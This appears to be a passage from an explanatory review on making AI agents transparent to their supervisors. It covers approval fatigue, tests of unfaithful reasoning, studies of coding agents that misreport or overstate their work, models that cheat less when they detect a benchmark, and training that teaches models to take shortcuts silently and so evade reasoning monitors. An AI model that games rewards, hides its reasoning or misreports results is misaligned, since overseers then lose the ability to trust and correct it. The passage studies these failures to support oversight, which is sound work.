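They disagreed about how to present this. One suggested a scrollable group chat if the agents exchange messages, or a diagram if they follow a business process. Another objected that the interface doesn't have to be a chat just because the agents talk to each other. A diagram would probably suit the account example better, since the developer could see that only the account numbers had passed between the agents.

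The builders also wanted different information for different people, and Naik and colleagues group these needs into three kinds. Developers need detailed logs to find faults, users need to know what the system can and can't do, and people responsible for compliance need records of how it used data. One builder thought multi-agent systems were still too immature to offer much transparency to ordinary users. That view is risky if those users also approve the agents' actions.

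The "catch-22" in the title concerns timing. One participant thought that transparency was essential for long-term trust but that customers first want proof that a system works. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, they may be unable to examine a handover between agents because the system didn't record it. Recording the messages between agents from the start, even if few people ever read them, would let companies build better displays later.

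### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising. If they are right, better displays may not be enough. One reason they give is that reviewing mostly good work makes people less attentive, which resembles Endsley's automation conundrum. They add that people who leave the work to an agent get less practice at doing it themselves, and so lose the knowledge and judgement they need to supervise well.

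They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, it will count a tired user's quick approval as a success. The agents could then learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely.

Some parts of this argument are better supported than others. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test is good evidence that attention fades within a session, but it doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on early evidence that people who wrote essays with language models had reduced brain connectivity, and writing an essay is quite unlike supervising an agent. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that at least some people stay alert. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues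 present it as a potential problem and don't demonstrate it in a working system.

Some of their remedies are changes to the interface. An agent could group related actions, so the user reviews one meaningful piece of work instead of 30 commands. Before an important step, it could offer alternatives or ask what evidence would change the user's mind. It could also ask users to write down their own view before seeing its recommendation. If the developer had first defined an unused account as one with "no logins and no payments", they would have a good chance of noticing that the agent's plan covered only logins.

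A display can't give reviewers knowledge they lack, or more time when their employer rewards them for approving as much code as possible. For these problems, Mitchell and colleagues propose breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the work. These measures cost money and use up some of the time that agents save. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that users may dislike interfaces designed to reduce over-reliance, and that measuring how carefully people review could turn into workplace surveillance.

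Anthropic responded to the same fatigue by removing most of the requests. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automatic checks for anything that doesn't require judgement, but they and Anthropic disagree about whether to use the attention this saves for harder questions or to let the agent run for longer. An automatic check could block the deletion of any accounts until there is a backup, but the developer should still decide whether a paying customer who never logs in counts as inactive.

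## Does the agent's account match what it does?

An explanation can help an operator only if it describes what the agent is doing. In the SAT experiments, researchers could assume this because they scripted the agent's reasons or computed them from its state. A language model writes its own explanation the way it writes any other text. It may write that it chose last login "because this is the best sign that an account is inactive", but nothing guarantees that it chose for that reason.

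Faithfulness is how well an agent's account of its plan or reasons matches what produced its behaviour. A faithful account can still be wrong about the world. The planner that rejected the near drone gave its real reason, which was that the drone had no thermal camera. The reason was mistaken, but it helped the operator find the outdated record. If the planner had given an unfaithful reason, the operator would have tried to correct something that had no effect on the decision.

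### Three ways an account can fail

**The agent doesn't follow the plan it shows.** *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes track tests in which a car's planning software chose paths that would have hit a cyclist. The dashboard showed those paths, but the car stopped instead of following them because a separate safety system brakes when a collision is imminent. That departure from the plan prevented an accident, but the agent in He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment departed from its plan by choosing unsuitable itineraries for Japan.

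**An agent's stated reasons can leave out what influenced its answer.** In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Some questions came with a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. In 46 per cent of the cases where a model switched to that answer, its written reasoning did not acknowledge the professor's influence.

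**The agent misreports its result.** In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) examined runs that an automatic grader had flagged as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model described its solutions so convincingly that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong. But the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, enough to change what the code did.

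A record of the agent's actions can help operators detect a false report or an abandoned plan. It is much less useful for detecting a false explanation of why the agent acted, because two agents can take the same action for different reasons and leave identical logs.

### Planting a reason to see if the model mentions it

Researchers usually don't know a model's true reason for an answer, so they plant one. The test works like this:

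1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If it switches to the hinted answer, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer, so an operator shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of honesty.

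Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. Text hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young then checked in two ways whether the model acknowledged the hint. In the first, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, software searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three models judged only the cases where the search found none.

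| Hint | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "In a previous conversation, you selected this answer" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists it as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
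| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The professor hint shows how much the result depends on the definition. A model that mentions the professor but claims to have reached the answer independently passes the phrase search but may fail the judge's test. The judge's test is better for an operator who wants to know what drove a decision. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human labels, so the true rate is uncertain.

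Models' scores also ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent by the single judge, and larger models were not consistently more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly double Anthropic's figure for the same model. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The two percentages therefore can't show that the model improved.

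The hint about a previous conversation may be the most relevant to agents, because they often build on their own earlier conclusions. If an agent decides in its first hour that "unused" means "no login", it may rely on that decision for the rest of the night without mentioning it again.

Models most often acknowledged the two hints that involved breaking or exploiting rules. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Written reasoning may therefore be more useful for detecting misconduct than for explaining ordinary decisions.

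Most operators read the agent's final answer or summary instead of its reasoning, and the answer discloses far less. In a rougher comparison based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion paper, found that 55.4 per cent of cases had an acknowledgement only in the reasoning, and almost none had one only in the answer. An interface that shows the summary but hides the reasoning therefore leaves out the text more likely to disclose a hint.

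These tests can make a model's account look less or more faithful than it is. A model that switched to the hinted answer by chance had nothing to acknowledge, while one that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences that nobody planted. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In peralice's tentative experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on one task, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt included a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark.

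### Why pressure on the account can spoil it

Developers may be tempted to penalize a model's reasoning during training when it shows that the model is about to cheat. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which this happened by accident, because a penalty for shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, so the results don't describe Argon.

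According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent over the course of training. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less often.

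If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs of them, from 100 to 126, the number the agent didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46. A supervisor who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking, even though the unmentioned shortcuts had roughly quadrupled.

A simple example shows why training can have this effect. An honest attempt earns 6 points on average, because it sometimes fails, and a shortcut earns 10. The model loses 5 points if its reasoning mentions a shortcut:

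| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 10 |

With the penalty, an honest attempt earns more reward than an open shortcut, but a silent shortcut earns the most, and training strengthens whatever earns the most. The model doesn't need to intend any deception. If the developers could detect the shortcut in the code, they could penalize both kinds of shortcut, and the honest attempt would earn the most. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accident to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

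Training can also distort an agent's final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that rewards may favour responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language models acting as judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of success. An agent trained on such a judge's scores can raise them by writing confident endings, whether or not the work succeeded.

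Avoiding penalties may not be enough to keep written reasoning useful. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that being able to read a model's reasoning is valuable but fragile, and that developers should consider how their decisions affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance, since a model that can't control its written reasoning will have trouble hiding anything in it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception and has strong control over its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for such control didn't exist yet.

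By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some changes in architecture let models solve more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give them more control over the reasoning they do write. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. This may already be happening. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

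Some kinds of training may reverse the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning for how much information it gives about the model's output, without penalizing any particular content. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because of training against a monitor, and all three improved. But an answer can be perfectly predictable from reasoning that omits the professor who prompted it, so this reward doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the real cause.

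### Checking the account against a record

Operators can check an agent's reported results more easily than its stated reasons, and they have good cause to check them. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9 per cent of runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 per cent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the unread files. Runs with misleading reports were also more likely than runs that opened every file to miss planted defects.

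*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 339 false or unsupported claims that coding agents admitted after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3 per cent overstated success, and the rest misreported what the agent had observed, cited evidence that didn't support the claim, or gave a faulty technical explanation. Some overstatements came with real edits and passing checks, which would make them hard to spot. The sample contains only claims that users challenged, so it can't be used to estimate how common false reports are.

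Operators can check many of these claims against a log, provided that the software running the agent's tools writes the log and the model can't edit it. If the agent reports reviewing all 14 files and the log shows that it opened 11, the interface can put "3 files not opened" beside the claim. A reliable log shows that the recorded calls took place and returned the recorded results. It can't show that the agent used a file properly after opening it, and it misses anything the agent does through a channel that the software doesn't record.

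The final state of the system is better evidence of whether an agent succeeded than the list of its actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* compared agents' claims with the contents of a database after tasks in simulated personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, false claims of success made up 75.8 per cent of failures. Some agents declared the task done after only reading the data. Easier tasks had higher rates of false success, so operators shouldn't limit checks of the final state to difficult work. If they use a second model to check, they should give it the state of the database as well as the agent's closing message.

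Software can also compare the log with the plan the operator approved, and block each step until the previous one is logged as successful. This can guarantee that the agent doesn't skip or reorder the steps the software checks, provided the plan is specific enough for the software to recognize each one. A step like "Tidy up the database" is too vague because almost any action would match it.

Comparing an agent's actions with its plan won't show whether the plan was right. The agent that deleted paying customers' accounts followed its plan exactly. The comparison will also flag good departures, such as the car's emergency stop for the cyclist, so an operator needs to know why the agent departed from the plan before treating the departure as a fault.

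### Proving that a status display is correct

For some agents, designers can prove in advance that the display will match the agent's internal state. In *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021) did this for a drone built on the belief-desire-intention framework. Software can read such an agent's lists of beliefs and tasks directly.

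Archibald and colleagues started from a programming language that removed a task from the agent's list when nothing more could be done, so an operator could not tell from the list whether the task had succeeded or failed. They gave every task one of four labels: pending, active, success or failure. They also added rules that alert a person to particular situations. For example, if the engine malfunctions and the drone parks itself, the belief "parked" triggers a message with the drone's location.

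They then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. The drone model had 44 states. The checker confirmed that a completed task is always eventually labelled "success" and a blocked one "failure", and that the belief "parked" always leads the agent to take on the task of sending its location. Unlike testing, which only samples a system's behaviour, this check covers every sequence of events in the model.

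The proof doesn't cover the world outside the model. If a faulty sensor makes the drone believe that it has reached its destination, the display will correctly show that belief and still mislead the operator. The proof also applies to the software only if the software behaves like the model. A language-model agent has no such list of beliefs to check, though designers could apply the same method to the ordinary software around it, such as the part that tracks which steps are complete.

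A verified number can also be unhelpful. The drone's progress is its current step number divided by the total number of steps. Receiving the task and choosing a plan both count as steps, so with a two-action plan, the display shows 2/4, or 50 per cent, before the drone has taken any action. After the first action it shows 75 per cent. If that action fails and the drone switches to a three-action plan, progress falls to 2/5, or 40 per cent. These calculations are correct, but an operator would probably read the percentage as the share of time or work completed.

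### Building the explanation into the decision

Many robots learn their behaviour from examples and have no readable beliefs or plans. The self-driving study addresses this by requiring the planner to base its decisions on concepts that people understand. Its method, Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), modifies a planner trained on 80 hours of expert human driving.

The original planner generates 146 possible paths, scores each for how closely it resembles human driving, and chooses the highest. It calculates the score from internal numbers that mean nothing to a person. CW-Net adds a step in between:

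1. The network describes each path in the current scene as a set of internal numbers, z.
2. A classifier, C, converts these into values for eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
3. A new final layer, R′, calculates the score from the concept values alone.

The car therefore follows the path with the highest R′(C(z)). The researchers trained the classifier on labelled driving scenes and trained the final layer to copy the original planner's choices. They left the rest of the network unchanged. In simulation, driving performance differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent.

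The concept values on the dashboard are the ones that determined the score, because the final layer receives nothing else. But the concepts may not match the road. The classifier's average precision was 23 per cent, so when it reported a concept, it was usually wrong. The display also doesn't show how much weight the final layer gave each concept, so the concept with the highest percentage isn't necessarily the one that affected the score most.

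Even so, wrong concepts can explain wrong behaviour, as three surprises on a private track showed:

| What the car did | What the display showed | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped near a passenger pickup zone | Close to another vehicle | After the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it drove on |
| Braked beside a traffic cone | Approaching a stopped vehicle, although there was none | It braked at the same place after they removed the cone |
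| Stopped for a cyclist | Less than 1 per cent for "close to cyclist" | The planner received no data about cyclists, and the backup system had braked |

The driver had blamed the pickup zone in the first case and the cone in the second. In the third, the car seemed to be working well, but the low reading prompted the driver to approach the cyclist more slowly. The third case may be the most valuable, because the display revealed a weakness that wasn't visible in the car's behaviour.

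The pickup-zone test used a simpler version of CW-Net in which the classifier ran alongside the scoring layer instead of feeding into it, so its design did not guarantee that its explanations were faithful. The better evidence for the explanation it gave is that the car's behaviour changed when the driver moved it away from the parked vehicles. Operators can test other explanations the same way, by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

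The researchers, some of whom work for the car's developer, Motional, then showed replays of these events to nine Motional drivers and engineers and 30 members of the public. The explanations gave eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others a better understanding of why the car had acted as it did.

In the SAGAT study with the Las Vegas replays, the researchers analyzed answers from 99 of the 100 participants. One group saw CW-Net's concepts, while the other saw the car's speed and steering. After each of 12 clips, half of them surprising, participants answered six questions with two possible answers each. Four were about what the car had detected, one about why it acted and one about what it would do if something changed. These are the differences between the groups in standard deviations, where a positive number favours the explanations:

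| | Surprising clips | Unsurprising clips |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1.29 | 0.09 (not significant) |
| Comprehension | 1.00 | −0.51 (not significant) |
| Projection | 0.61 | −0.14 (not significant) |

The gains on surprising clips are large, though the perception score is higher partly because only one group's display listed what the planner had detected. The researchers conclude that explanations did no significant harm on ordinary clips. That is generous, because comprehension of those clips fell by a medium-sized amount, and the drop missed significance only after a correction for running several tests. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives p ≈ 0.01 without the correction. Explanations may therefore confuse people when a car is driving normally, even if they help when it does something odd.

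For safety reasons, a human drove the car in Las Vegas while CW-Net ran in the background, so the concepts on the screen hadn't caused the behaviour participants were trying to explain. The researchers chose moments when the human's driving resembled what the planner would have done. The study shows that people can understand and use such explanations. The evidence that the explanations match the real causes of the car's own behaviour comes from the network's design and the few events on the track.
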